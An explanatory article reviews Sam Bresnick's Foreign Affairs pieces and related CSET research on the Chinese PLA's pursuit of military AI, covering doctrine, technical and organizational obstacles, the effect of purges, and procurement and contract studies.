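# Sam Bresnick in Foreign Affairs on China's Military AI

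## What has Sam Bresnick written about China's military AI, and what is China trying to achieve?

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has published two articles in *Foreign Affairs* on how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese Communist Party's military, uses artificial intelligence. In *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (31 December 2024), he argued that Beijing was investing heavily in military AI but faced political and organizational problems in using it. In *China's AI Arsenal: The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working* (2 March 2026), he and his CSET colleagues Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued that the PLA now experiments with AI fast enough to keep the gap with the US military narrow.

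Bresnick studies AI in national security and US-China technology competition at CSET, a Washington policy research center that studies the security implications of new technologies. He previously researched Chinese foreign policy at Carnegie China, and before that worked as a journalist in Sri Lanka and a teacher in Thailand. As of October 2026, CSET's page on Bresnick listed about two dozen later items, including op-eds on Taiwan's military AI and Chinese reusable rockets, but no Foreign Affairs article after the one from March 2026.

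### The related writing

"China Bets Big on Military AI" is a short op-ed that CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, published in its online journal Bandwidth on 3 April 2024. It is separate from the two Foreign Affairs articles, but it outlines most of Bresnick's later argument: the PLA prizes battlefield information, hopes to exploit it with AI, and may lack the chips and skilled people to do so.

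Two months later, CSET published a much longer report, Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), for which he read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on AI and future war. On 18 July 2024, Foreign Policy published *Into the Minds of China's Military AI Experts*, about the first US-China dialogue on the risks of AI. In September, he wrote *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* for Lawfare, about Chinese experts who fear that AI could push a war out of control. The first Foreign Affairs article came out at the end of the year.

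In 2025, Bresnick and his colleagues turned from studying what Chinese experts write to studying what the PLA buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, September 2025) examined 2,857 contract award notices, the public notices that name the winner of a contract. Bresnick and McFaul followed it in October with a Foreign Policy article, *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*. In February 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) analyzed more than 9,000 requests for proposal (RFPs), notices in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites bids. The second Foreign Affairs article appeared a few weeks later. A CSET post of 20 April 2026, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, used the same procurement documents in the debate over chip exports.

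The doubts of 2024 come largely from journal articles, which give experts' opinions, while the alarm of 2026 comes largely from RFPs, which show what buyers intend to acquire. Neither source documents systems in use in the field.

### Three phases of modernization

Bresnick's account of China's aims has changed much less than his account of its progress. In the CEPA article, he starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Chinese strategists watched American forces find Iraqi units, decide quickly and hit them precisely, and concluded that superior information had been the decisive advantage. Over the following decades, they built their theory of war around gaining that advantage, or at least denying it to the enemy.

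Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three phases. The first, mechanization, means acquiring the modern ships, tanks and aircraft that the PLA once lacked. According to Pentagon figures cited in *Getting to World Class* (2024) by Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, the Chinese navy grew from 340 to 370 ships and the number of modern fighters rose from 800 to 1,300.

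Informatization, the next phase, connects those machines. Data links and digital networks let units share what they detect in real time, so a ship can, for example, fire at a target that only an aircraft has seen. Intelligentization adds AI to support decisions and automate operations. Probasco and colleagues describe one RFP for a system that can control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A network can carry orders to that many aircraft, but working out those orders and revising them as the fight changes requires software.

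*China's AI Arsenal* says China has made significant progress on the first two phases, but the PLA is still working on informatization while it pushes intelligentization. The later phase depends on the earlier one, because an algorithm that analyzes sensor data is of little use if the sensors cannot transmit their data. For this reason, Bresnick wrote in 2024 that AI would, for the time being, augment China's information-centered way of fighting rather than replace it.

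### Systems warfare

The PLA wants all this for systems warfare, which American documents usually call "system destruction warfare." PLA strategists see a modern military as a system of connected parts and expect future wars to be contests between such systems. They think the way to win is to paralyze the networks, sensors and command posts that hold the enemy force together. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security gave a US congressional commission much the same account as CSET's in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). Probasco and colleagues also quote the Pentagon's view that systems warfare is likely the PLA's "principal theory guiding its way of war."

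A campaign of this kind begins with a map of the enemy's system: the sensors that find targets, the communication links that carry data, the command centers where officers make decisions, the logistics hubs that supply units, and the ships, aircraft and missile batteries that fire. Some of these nodes matter far more than others because many units depend on them, such as a headquarters that directs a whole fleet or a satellite that supplies the fleet's targeting data.

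Once the PLA has found the critical nodes, it can strike them with missiles. Jamming or a cyberattack works as well if it disables a node when the enemy needs it. These attacks should paralyze the enemy force. Many of its ships and aircraft may survive, but their crews would no longer know where the PLA's forces are or what their own commanders want. They would lose "the will and ability to resist," a Chinese phrase that Bresnick quotes in the CEPA article. This approach appeals to the PLA, which expects to face the United States, because it would not have to destroy the American fleet ship by ship.

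A second concept, multi-domain precision warfare, describes how the PLA plans to carry this out. It would use big-data analysis and AI to find the weak points, then hit them with precision strikes from whichever domain suits (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace). This is difficult because a large military's weak points are not obvious, they move, and the enemy hides them. The PLA would have to collect and interpret an enormous amount of data, and act before it is out of date.

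AI has a role at each stage of that work, beginning with sensing. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, Beijing has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, and it hopes eventually to track US submarines around the globe. AI can help pick faint or disguised targets out of the sensor data. The next stage is data fusion, in which software combines radar, sonar, satellite images and other sources into one picture, so that three uncertain sightings may together yield a reliable one. One RFP describes this as "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location." For targeting, the PLA wants AI that identifies objects, passes their positions from sensors to weapons and helps guide missiles.

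The last stage is the decision, where AI decision-support systems gather and analyze information and suggest courses of action to commanders or political leaders. Other militaries have such systems too, and Probasco and colleagues include the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta among their examples. The PLA wants them for both tactical choices, such as which target to engage, and strategic ones. Some of its RFPs describe tools that would use news, social media and business data to forecast political tension or social unrest abroad.

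Speed is the common purpose. Military writers, including Chinese ones, often describe combat as an "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act, then repeat), a model developed by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation. Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick read expect AI to shorten the PLA's loop, and one promises a "1+1>2" effect, in which the connected force is worth more than the sum of its weapons.

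### Why Chinese leaders want AI in particular

The first reason is ambition. Chinese officials believe that AI could bring a new revolution in military affairs, a technological change that alters how armies fight, as mechanization did in the Second World War. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, has called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve," as a racing driver might pass a faster car in a bend. The United States spent decades building its lead in carriers, aircraft and combat experience, and China would need a long time to match it on the same terms. If AI changes what wins wars, part of that lead may matter less.

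That is a hope, and promoting it was part of Liu's work. The defense experts in Bresnick's sample largely share it, although most thought the United States was ahead in military AI when they wrote.

The other reason is that China's political and military leaders, according to *China's AI Arsenal*, "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and worry that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so hardly any of its serving officers have commanded in one. Many militaries buy AI decision-support systems to help capable staffs handle more information, but the PLA also hopes they will make up for officers whose judgment its leaders doubt. These systems may therefore matter more in China than elsewhere.

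Beijing also thinks its industry can supply the technology, provided the military can get access to it. China's state-owned defense conglomerates have struggled to develop what intelligentization requires, but its commercial companies are strong in facial recognition, robotics and large language models. Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into military work. McFaul and colleagues trace its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defense enterprises to make civilian goods to help the wider economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion itself in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defense policy. Support now flows mostly from the civilian economy to the PLA.

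The policy promotes technology transfer through closer ties between the civilian and defense sectors. It also aims to increase competition by lowering the barriers that keep civilian firms from bidding for defense contracts, an effort that McFaul and colleagues say has had mixed success. The policy extends well beyond AI. For example, Wuthnow notes that the PLA uses civilian ships and aircraft in military operations, which spares it the cost of a larger transport fleet. Beijing has used the policy's name less often in public in recent years, for reasons that remain unclear, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in its goals.

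Xi has reorganized the PLA for the same ends. Reforms that began in 2015 created a Strategic Support Force to develop electronic, psychological, cyber and space capabilities, and gave the Academy of Military Science the job of matching new technologies with new ways of fighting. By mid-2024, three separate forces for information support, cyberspace and aerospace had replaced the Strategic Support Force. The leadership seems not to have settled on the right structure for this kind of war.

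### Official dates and a vague goal

At the 2017 party congress, Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress toward informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization, for which he gave no date. Wuthnow lists three milestones in the current strategy, which the party announced in 2020. By 2027, the PLA is to "accelerate the integration" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. By 2035, it is to make comprehensive progress in modernizing its theory, organization, personnel and weapons. By 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, it should consist of "world-class forces."

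Americans also associate 2027 with Taiwan, because US officials have said that Xi told the PLA to be ready for a conflict over the island by then. The published milestone is less specific. Like the other two, it sets a direction without defining completion, so the PLA could accelerate integration every year without ever finishing, or declare success at any time. Wuthnow thinks this ambiguity lets the PLA set its own internal agendas and timelines. PLA analysts interpret the last goal as having capabilities on a par with the world's elite forces, perhaps above all those of the United States.

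Intelligentization is no clearer. A 2019 defense white paper and the five-year plan that began in 2021 both endorse it, yet when Bresnick published his report in June 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on exactly how AI fits into them. He calls the definitions "purposefully vague." Nobody outside the PLA can therefore check China's progress against an official list of requirements. Bresnick instead read what Chinese officers, engineers and academics write for one another, because their complaints are much more specific than the slogans.

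## What did he say in 2024 was holding the Chinese military back?

*The Obstacles to China's AI Power* is Bresnick's article on the PLA's political and organizational problems with AI. According to CSET's summary, China wants AI to improve decisions, make operations more precise and allocate resources better, but "significant challenges remain." The summary does not list those challenges.

Bresnick had named some obstacles that April, in the CEPA op-ed. He wrote that the PLA might lack skilled people and chips, and that US export controls had made the chip problem somewhat worse. He also wrote that the PLA's centralized decision-making might keep it from making good use of decision-support software. He told The Economist much the same, according to CSET's *How AI Is Changing Warfare*. The op-ed is short, and he offered no evidence in it for the points about people and command.

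The evidence Bresnick published is in his June 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which covers technology, standards and testing. He left out what his Chinese sources wrote about the workforce and about operational concepts, the PLA's ideas for how to fight with AI. The report is separate from the article, and because of these omissions it cannot by itself support the article's claims about politics and organization.

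### How he did the study

Bresnick kept hearing in Washington that China was catching up with the United States in military AI or pulling ahead, and that it cared less about the risks. In a Lawfare podcast, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he said that nobody had given him good evidence for either claim. Much of the case for the first rested on China's spending, "which is not the same as making a huge amount of progress." The amount of spending was also in doubt, since a figure of $100 billion a year for all Chinese AI had circulated in Washington, while CSET's own estimate, as he remembered it, was closer to $10 billion.

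Bresnick spent about six months reading Chinese papers on military AI. He searched CNKI, a Chinese database of academic papers, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with a military term. He found about 250 papers, of which 130 dealt with military AI. He read those in full and concentrated on the 59 that discuss barriers to building or using it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Of the other 11, eight give no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals managed by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

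Most of these writers are insiders writing for other insiders, though Bresnick doesn't claim that they influence policy. Many of them would not know about secret programs, and those who did could hardly publish what they knew. Bresnick thinks they may face less censorship than the mass media, but censors may still have removed papers, and writers with careers to protect may have held back. He allowed for this by treating recommendations as signs of weakness. If a writer urges the PLA to develop better testing standards, Bresnick infers that the current ones are poor. That inference makes sense for a cautious officer, but less for an engineer who wants funding for his own field and so has a reason to call it neglected.

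The search could also easily miss a paper on AI for supply or maintenance, because its military terms were "weapon," "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability." More than half of the 130 papers did not discuss barriers. Bresnick usually writes that "some" or "several" authors raise a problem, so a reader cannot rank the problems by how often they come up.

The sample ends in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it contains very little about large language models. Nearly all the papers also predate the October 2022 US controls on chip exports. A few already included calls for China to make its own advanced chips, and the controls strengthened the case for doing so.

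### Problems from sensor to strike

The kind of attack the PLA has in mind begins with sensors. The bluntest complaint about China's comes from the vice chairman of the China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance, who writes that Chinese firms make many kinds of sensors but that their quality is far below that of the best foreign ones. He fears that the rivalry with the United States will make it "impossible" to obtain the most advanced technology abroad, and he asks for an industrial policy that would fund Chinese companies in his own industry. Other authors call China's underwater sensors inadequate, which is a problem for a military that hopes to track American submarines. They add that it is hard to tell a warship from a civilian vessel in crowded waters, and that decoys and camouflage could easily fool Chinese sensors. Some suggest making up for poor quality by using large numbers of sensors.

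Sensor data then has to reach someone who can use it. Drones produce more and more video, and military data links often lack the bandwidth to carry it. The aircraft or ship that collects the data often has to process it too, because it cannot send it to a processing center in real time. Jamming can cut a drone off from its ground station. Long-range data links are difficult, perhaps impossible, underwater, so an unmanned submarine cannot easily coordinate with other forces. Swarms need even more communication because each drone has to keep exchanging data with the others, while an ordinary remote-controlled drone needs only a link to its operator. Several authors conclude that drones should make more decisions themselves. That would reduce the need for communications, but only if commanders trusted the software.

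AI systems also need data to learn from. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy report that the Chinese military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it, which introduces errors and prevents other units from training their systems on it. China's long peace has left the PLA with almost no combat data, so it relies on exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of battle. A model trained on data from exercises may behave differently in a war. Even combat data would need labels identifying what each image or signal shows, and some authors doubt that anyone could label it reliably when the enemy is trying to deceive them. Sharing data between units is also a problem. Bresnick gave McBrien the example of one unit that has good drone images for training computer vision and another that has none and never sees the first unit's images.

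The authors propose that the PLA could work around the shortage by generating artificial data or using transfer learning, in which a model trained on one problem helps to solve a similar one that has few examples. It could also put human expertise into a form that machines can use, or hire commercial companies that are good at processing data. These methods help most when a new situation resembles an earlier one, so they would help less with an American-led war over Taiwan, for which the PLA has no earlier case.

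Another obstacle is trust in the AI itself. A neural network may recommend a target without giving a reason that an officer can check. Many of the authors worry that soldiers would ignore such advice, and others worry that soldiers would rely on it too much. An enemy can also fool a network with adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to make it err, so that it might mistake a decoy for a missile launcher. Some of the complaints are now out of date. Authors in 2020–2022 described AI as unable to reason beyond mathematical calculation, but language models can now do more than that. The worry about unexplained advice still applies to the newer models.

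An enemy could also attack the network. PLA-affiliated authors cite a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced military is vulnerable. An intruder could tamper with an algorithm or contaminate its training data, and the PLA might not find out until the system failed in combat.

Finally, all these parts have to work together. Authors complain that developers build military systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions," without common standards for data, algorithms or communications, so one company's drone may not be able to exchange information with another's. Testing and evaluation should catch such faults, but each drone would have to be tested alone and then in a swarm, because a drone that works alone may fail in a group. Tests are also expensive and can cause accidents, and no test program can cover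 every situation a war might produce. Bresnick told McBrien that China seemed to be only beginning to work out how to do this.

### What the United States shares

Based on public assessments and officials' statements, Bresnick thinks the Chinese and American militaries both have trouble making AI trustworthy, using their data, and protecting their networks and communications. He thinks China has more trouble than the United States with military data, sensors, standards, and testing and evaluation. American forces can draw on data from decades of recent operations, while the PLA has trouble getting data in the first place.

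Bresnick did not compare the two countries systematically. One group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy," which he suspects is an exaggeration. Several of the papers that put the United States ahead cite publicly reported American tests. Militaries publicize successful tests more readily than failures, which may lead the Chinese authors to overrate American capabilities, just as it leads some Americans to overrate China's.

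The complaints also do not show that the PLA will hold back. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, read about 370 articles on military theory from the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The articles were published in 2023, just after the period Bresnick's sample covers. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, and 40 discussed its use in decision-making. The PLA Daily writers knew the weaknesses of ChatGPT and similar models. They wrote that because such a model predicts the next word from its training data, its answers to military questions outside that data are random.

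They were still enthusiastic. Some expected AI to progress from answering commanders' questions about past wars to drafting whole operational plans, and then to dominating decisions in battle. One argument was that AI could probably surpass most commanders, since it had already beaten 90 percent of candidates in the US bar exam. Another was that the problems of present-day warfare would cease to matter, just as horse manure in the streets of early 20th-century London did once people drove cars.

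Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the limits of AI but is betting on it anyway because it wants to set the rules of the next war. He is unsure whether the bet will succeed. Air-power theorists of the 1920s wrongly thought bombing alone could win wars. But Germany developed its ideas about tank warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 it defeated a French army that had more and better tanks.

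### Commanders and commissars

Some of the barriers in Bresnick's report are organizational at root. The PLA doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to stop keeping records on paper or to make its services share data. But the report does not examine whether the PLA's command style suits AI, a question other people's work addresses.

Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who twice served as a military attaché in China, thinks PLA commanders are afraid to act before their political commissars approve (*Defense Dossier*, Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024). A commissar represents the Communist Party and shares responsibility for a unit's decisions with its commander. Wortzel thinks disagreements between the two can slow a decision or paralyze the leadership. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army analysis, also describes this shared responsibility,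 with political officers at every level from the company upward.

This could waste the advantage that the PLA wants from AI. Suppose a decision-support system recommends a strike on a ship that will be out of range in ten minutes. If the commander and the commissar need fifteen minutes to agree, they will miss the chance to strike however fast the software is. They could avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance on what the commander may do alone, but that would require the party to delegate. Wortzel establishes that the dual system exists and gives good reasons to expect trouble, but he writes only that it "may hinder" AI-supported decisions and doesn't describe a case in which it delayed one.

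The party's desire for control could also speed up the adoption of AI. Stokes told the congressional commission in 2024 that commanders might distrust systems whose workings they cannot see, but that Chinese leaders might just as easily trust programmable machines more than people. He thought it was too early to say which tendency would win. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* develops the second possibility, suggesting that if corruption persists in the high command, leaders may turn to AI to bypass disloyal officers. The PLA could then buy a lot of AI and still use it badly, a problem that counting purchases would not reveal.

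Stokes adds obstacles that Bresnick's report does not cover. China modernized its forces partly by copying or stealing foreign technology, but intelligentization requires it to invent weapons and ways of fighting that nobody has yet. The ships and aircraft China bought in the past two decades will cost more to maintain as they age, which could leave less money for AI. Stokes also worried that the Strategic Support Force, which seemed to control most of the PLA's AI resources, would be reluctant to share them. The PLA dissolved that force a few months later, and it is unclear whether its three successors share any better.

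### Purges and bad data

Xi's purges have worsened the organizational problems since 2024. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, uses a Pentagon list of 43 senior officers purged between 2023 and December 2025. Most of them had operational backgrounds, whereas an earlier purge, from 2012 to 2015, hit political commissars hardest. In January 2026, Beijing announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department.

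Analysts disagree about the reasons for the purges. Some see a struggle between factions, or a leader who removes anyone strong enough to threaten him. Wuthnow compared the officers' careers and found that most had no close link to one another or to a rival of Xi's. He thinks Xi mainly wants to clean up the PLA and get it ready for war, though he grants that fear of a rival may explain Zhang's fall. The purges have probably made the PLA less ready in the short run, because many key posts are empty or filled by less experienced officers.

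The gaps in the military's leadership have lasted. By August 2026, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that on 29 October the party promoted the Central Military Commission's only remaining general to the Politburo. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counted 33 expulsions from the party that day and only two of the commission's seven seats filled, one of them by Xi.

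Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects the purges with AI. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number insisting that a human commander makes the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase follows the growth in articles that mention AI, from 967 to 2,513, but the newspaper has not softened its position as its coverage of AI has grown. So the PLA is promising to rely on experienced commanders while Xi removes them. The PLA Daily is an official newspaper, so its articles show what the PLA is willing to print, and officers may privately think otherwise.

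Lim also argues that an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that his unit is ready when it is not. If a decision-support system uses that report without checking it, it may recommend an attack with missiles that do not work or crews that have not trained. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) similarly warns that planning tools trained on politically filtered intelligence could make Chinese leaders overconfident about a war over Taiwan.

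At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results," which is evidence that false reporting occurs. Neither Lim nor FPRI identifies a Chinese AI system that gave bad advice because of it, so that link remains an inference. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss AI alongside data integrity, but none that mentions the purges as a cause of bad data. That may only be because no one can publish such a claim in the commission's own newspaper.

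Lim also limits the argument to systems that depend on human reports, such as those that use readiness, supply and personnel records to advise commanders. Software that finds ships in satellite images or submarines in sonar data is much less affected, because its main inputs don't come from frightened officers.

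## Why did he and his co-authors say in 2026 that China's strategy is working?

Bresnick sounded more impressed in *China's AI Arsenal*, published fourteen months after *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*. He, Probasco and McFaul argue that the PLA is making progress without waiting for breakthroughs. It tests existing AI in many small, cheap and quick projects, and bets that modest improvements will add up. Some projects will fail, but the three expect the PLA to learn from them and so keep the gap with the American military narrow.

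The argument also depends on China's civilian industry. Chinese companies already update their products quickly in smart manufacturing, robotics and batteries, and Beijing offers them subsidies and tax incentives to adapt those products for military use. Bresnick and his co-authors think this could help the armed forces improve just as quickly. They consider speed important because China and the United States are running similar experiments, so neither may keep a technical lead for long. Some PLA requests closely resemble American programs, such as the Pentagon's Replicator plan to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones.

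They concede that the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, and that the PLA has yet to integrate AI across its forces. The war in Ukraine has shown how much integration involves, since an army with good drones must also train operators quickly, plan attacks and keep its units from destroying one another's drones. They also acknowledge that the PLA lacks combat experience and military data, such as classified images of weapons and records of the signals that particular radars emit.

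### More than 9,000 requests

Much of the evidence comes from the RFP study. Probasco and colleagues started with PLA procurement documents from January 2023 to December 2024 and used keyword searches and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out more than 9,000 related to AI. The model translated these into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese text for the requests they analyzed.

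Their definition of "AI-related" is broad. Outside medicine, it covers anything that may involve developing or deploying AI, hardware that may enable it, and the collection, processing or labeling of data. Requests about maintaining secure networks seldom mention AI explicitly, and in some requests about satellites the researchers could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. They included the doubtful cases, so the total probably overstates how much AI the PLA was openly asking for, but it excludes secret purchases.

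Most of the requests have small budgets, many give the supplier only three to six months to finish, and none is for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues infer that many are trial purchases and that the PLA does not expect every one to succeed. Short deadlines let the PLA find out early which ideas fail. But many requests accept only bidders that have operated for at least three years, which limits this openness to new ideas by shutting out young start-ups.

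Much of the PLA's interest is in the sea. It wants software that recognizes submarines by their sound, and models that predict how water temperature changes with depth, which affects how well sonar works. It also asked for a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of sea surface height and temperature. For space, it wants algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit precisely enough to track and possibly target it.

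Other requests are more mundane. One is for a security system with more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of smart translation glasses. Another is for quick translation of Ukrainian documents. A third is for AI that tests encryption methods, including one that is probably MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suspect that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones. They did not count the requests by purpose, because many lack detail or serve several purposes. They can therefore describe where interest seemed concentrated but cannot rank the PLA's priorities.

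### From a request to a working system

The request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles, shows how much work can lie between requesting a capability and having it. At that range, the curve of the Earth blocks direct radio contact between a ground station and a low-flying drone, so the system would need satellites or relay aircraft. Its software would have to divide the work among the drones, keep them from colliding, and reassign tasks when the enemy shoots some down. The enemy would also jam the links, so each drone would need instructions to follow when it lost contact. The PLA could not rely on the system until it had flown dozens of aircraft together while somebody tried to disrupt them.

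Probasco and colleagues report the two numbers but no supplier, price or test result. We know from the request that somebody in the PLA thought such a system was worth having and possible to build.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how far the PLA had come. It reviewed more than 100 Chinese journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It found only conceptual discussions, and no publicized results, on using AI to coordinate several machines or to speed up the cycle from observation to action. It adds that in Ukraine, where both sides have strong reasons to innovate, people still fly most drones by hand and the drones do not coordinate. The PLA may have kept better results secret, and the researchers sometimes had only the abstract of an article.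 Still, a military that publishes excited reports about its unmanned vehicles would have some reason to publicize a successful swarm.

Another PLA request, for an "intelligent deepfake system," would be much easier to fulfill. The system would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and turn them into a "fake sample library." Operators could search the library by keyword or by describing an object or action, then replace the face or head of a person in a video or generate a whole scene with sound. The PLA separately requested four models for detecting such fakes and three data sets for testing them.

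Commercial software can already do much of this, so a competent company could probably deliver something usable within months. Quick, cheap projects suit that kind of product better than they suit the control of 80 aircraft, where most of the work comes after the prototype. The strategy could therefore succeed early in propaganda, translation and image analysis but progress slowly in coordinated combat.

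### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues studied contract awards, which are a step closer to real systems because the PLA has at least chosen a supplier. Their 2,857 notices, also from 2023 and 2024, name 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. For the 338 that won two or more, the researchers used company websites and business registrations to establish who owned them and how old they were.

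Of those 338 repeat winners, 243 report no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues call them nontraditional vendors. These firms won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and two-thirds of them date from after 2010. But their contracts were small:

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
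| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The old defense industry still leads this market, although civilian firms have a real place in it. The state-owned companies took about 63 percent of the disclosed money and the nontraditional vendors about 26 percent. Eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the leading state-owned company, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92.

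The label "nontraditional" is also loose, because it depends on what a company discloses about itself. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts in this group, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the sale. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden, also in the group, has received large investments from two regional governments. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

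The pattern is older than the term "emerging" suppliers might suggest. *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's 2021 study of PLA purchases, identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. Civilian firms have kept selling to the PLA even though Beijing now seldom mentions military-civil fusion. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) attributes this reticence to the trouble the policy caused in relations with Washington.

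The evidence of growing competition is mixed. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they appear to have bid for, about the same as state-owned companies, at 63 percent. But each notice lists at most three bidders, so both true rates are probably lower, and the comparison could change if every losing bid were visible. The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent.

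The sums are small for a military of this size. The 2,090 notices that disclose a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's total military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year. Many contract titles also suggest early work. Beijing University of Technology won a contract for a "proof-of-concept prototype" of navigation hardware for a swarm, and PIESAT, a satellite-data company, won $222,111 for a virtual system for practicing with drones. These purchases are useful and fit the authors' account of cheap experimentation, but they are not enough to equip an army.

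### What the PLA is using

The word "working" appears in the subtitle Foreign Affairs gave the article, and magazine editors often write subtitles. In the text, Bresnick and his co-authors write that "the PLA is delivering," but their first example is a swarm of drones that it "is developing." They support the claim with requests for proposals (RFPs), but Probasco and colleagues warn in the RFP study that these "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted."

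Some systems have reached the armed forces. The PLA Rocket Force has flown the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone made by Sichuan Tengden, on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector sold the PLA a complete military system. The sale is strong evidence that civilian suppliers can now enter a market that only state-owned companies used to supply. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a human crew can fly such missions by remote control and McFaul and colleagues mention no AI on board.

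The best evidence for AI itself comes from less dramatic uses. Wang and colleagues found reports from several parts of China of PLA units using AI to manage supply information, and many articles on its use in education and simulated training. The articles on training fit the statement in *China's AI Arsenal* that officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model their competitors' behavior. All this evidence depends on Chinese sources, and official media have an interest in making the PLA look modern.

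The military parade of September 2025 calls for the same caution. The PLA clearly has unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft to show, but no one can tell from a parade whether they find the right targets or keep working under jamming. Before the event, the official People's Daily highlighted three examples of "intelligent" technology. One was unmanned combat systems, but the other two were simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for registering and monitoring equipment.

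Chinese companies also sell software like the decision-support systems in the requests. Defense One (2025) describes U-Tenet's Tianji, a "decision-making brain" that helps plan operations and analyze intelligence. According to a Chinese consulting firm, U-Tenet built its products on a database of more than a million documents and 300 terabytes of military images. A database that large might ease the PLA's shortage of data if its contents are accurate and relevant. Defense One cautions that the PLA will benefit from its investment only if it can validate and refine such tools in real conditions.

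Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who wrote the October 2025 chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), concluded that analysts outside China cannot accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI, because they lack systematic and reliable information. PLA researchers themselves expect AI-enabled command to be a long way off. Nouwens suggests that if Chinese civilian organizations succeed in using AI to make decisions, the PLA may be getting closer too. Their success could indicate whether the software is good enough, but it would be weaker evidence of whether commanders trust it or use it well.

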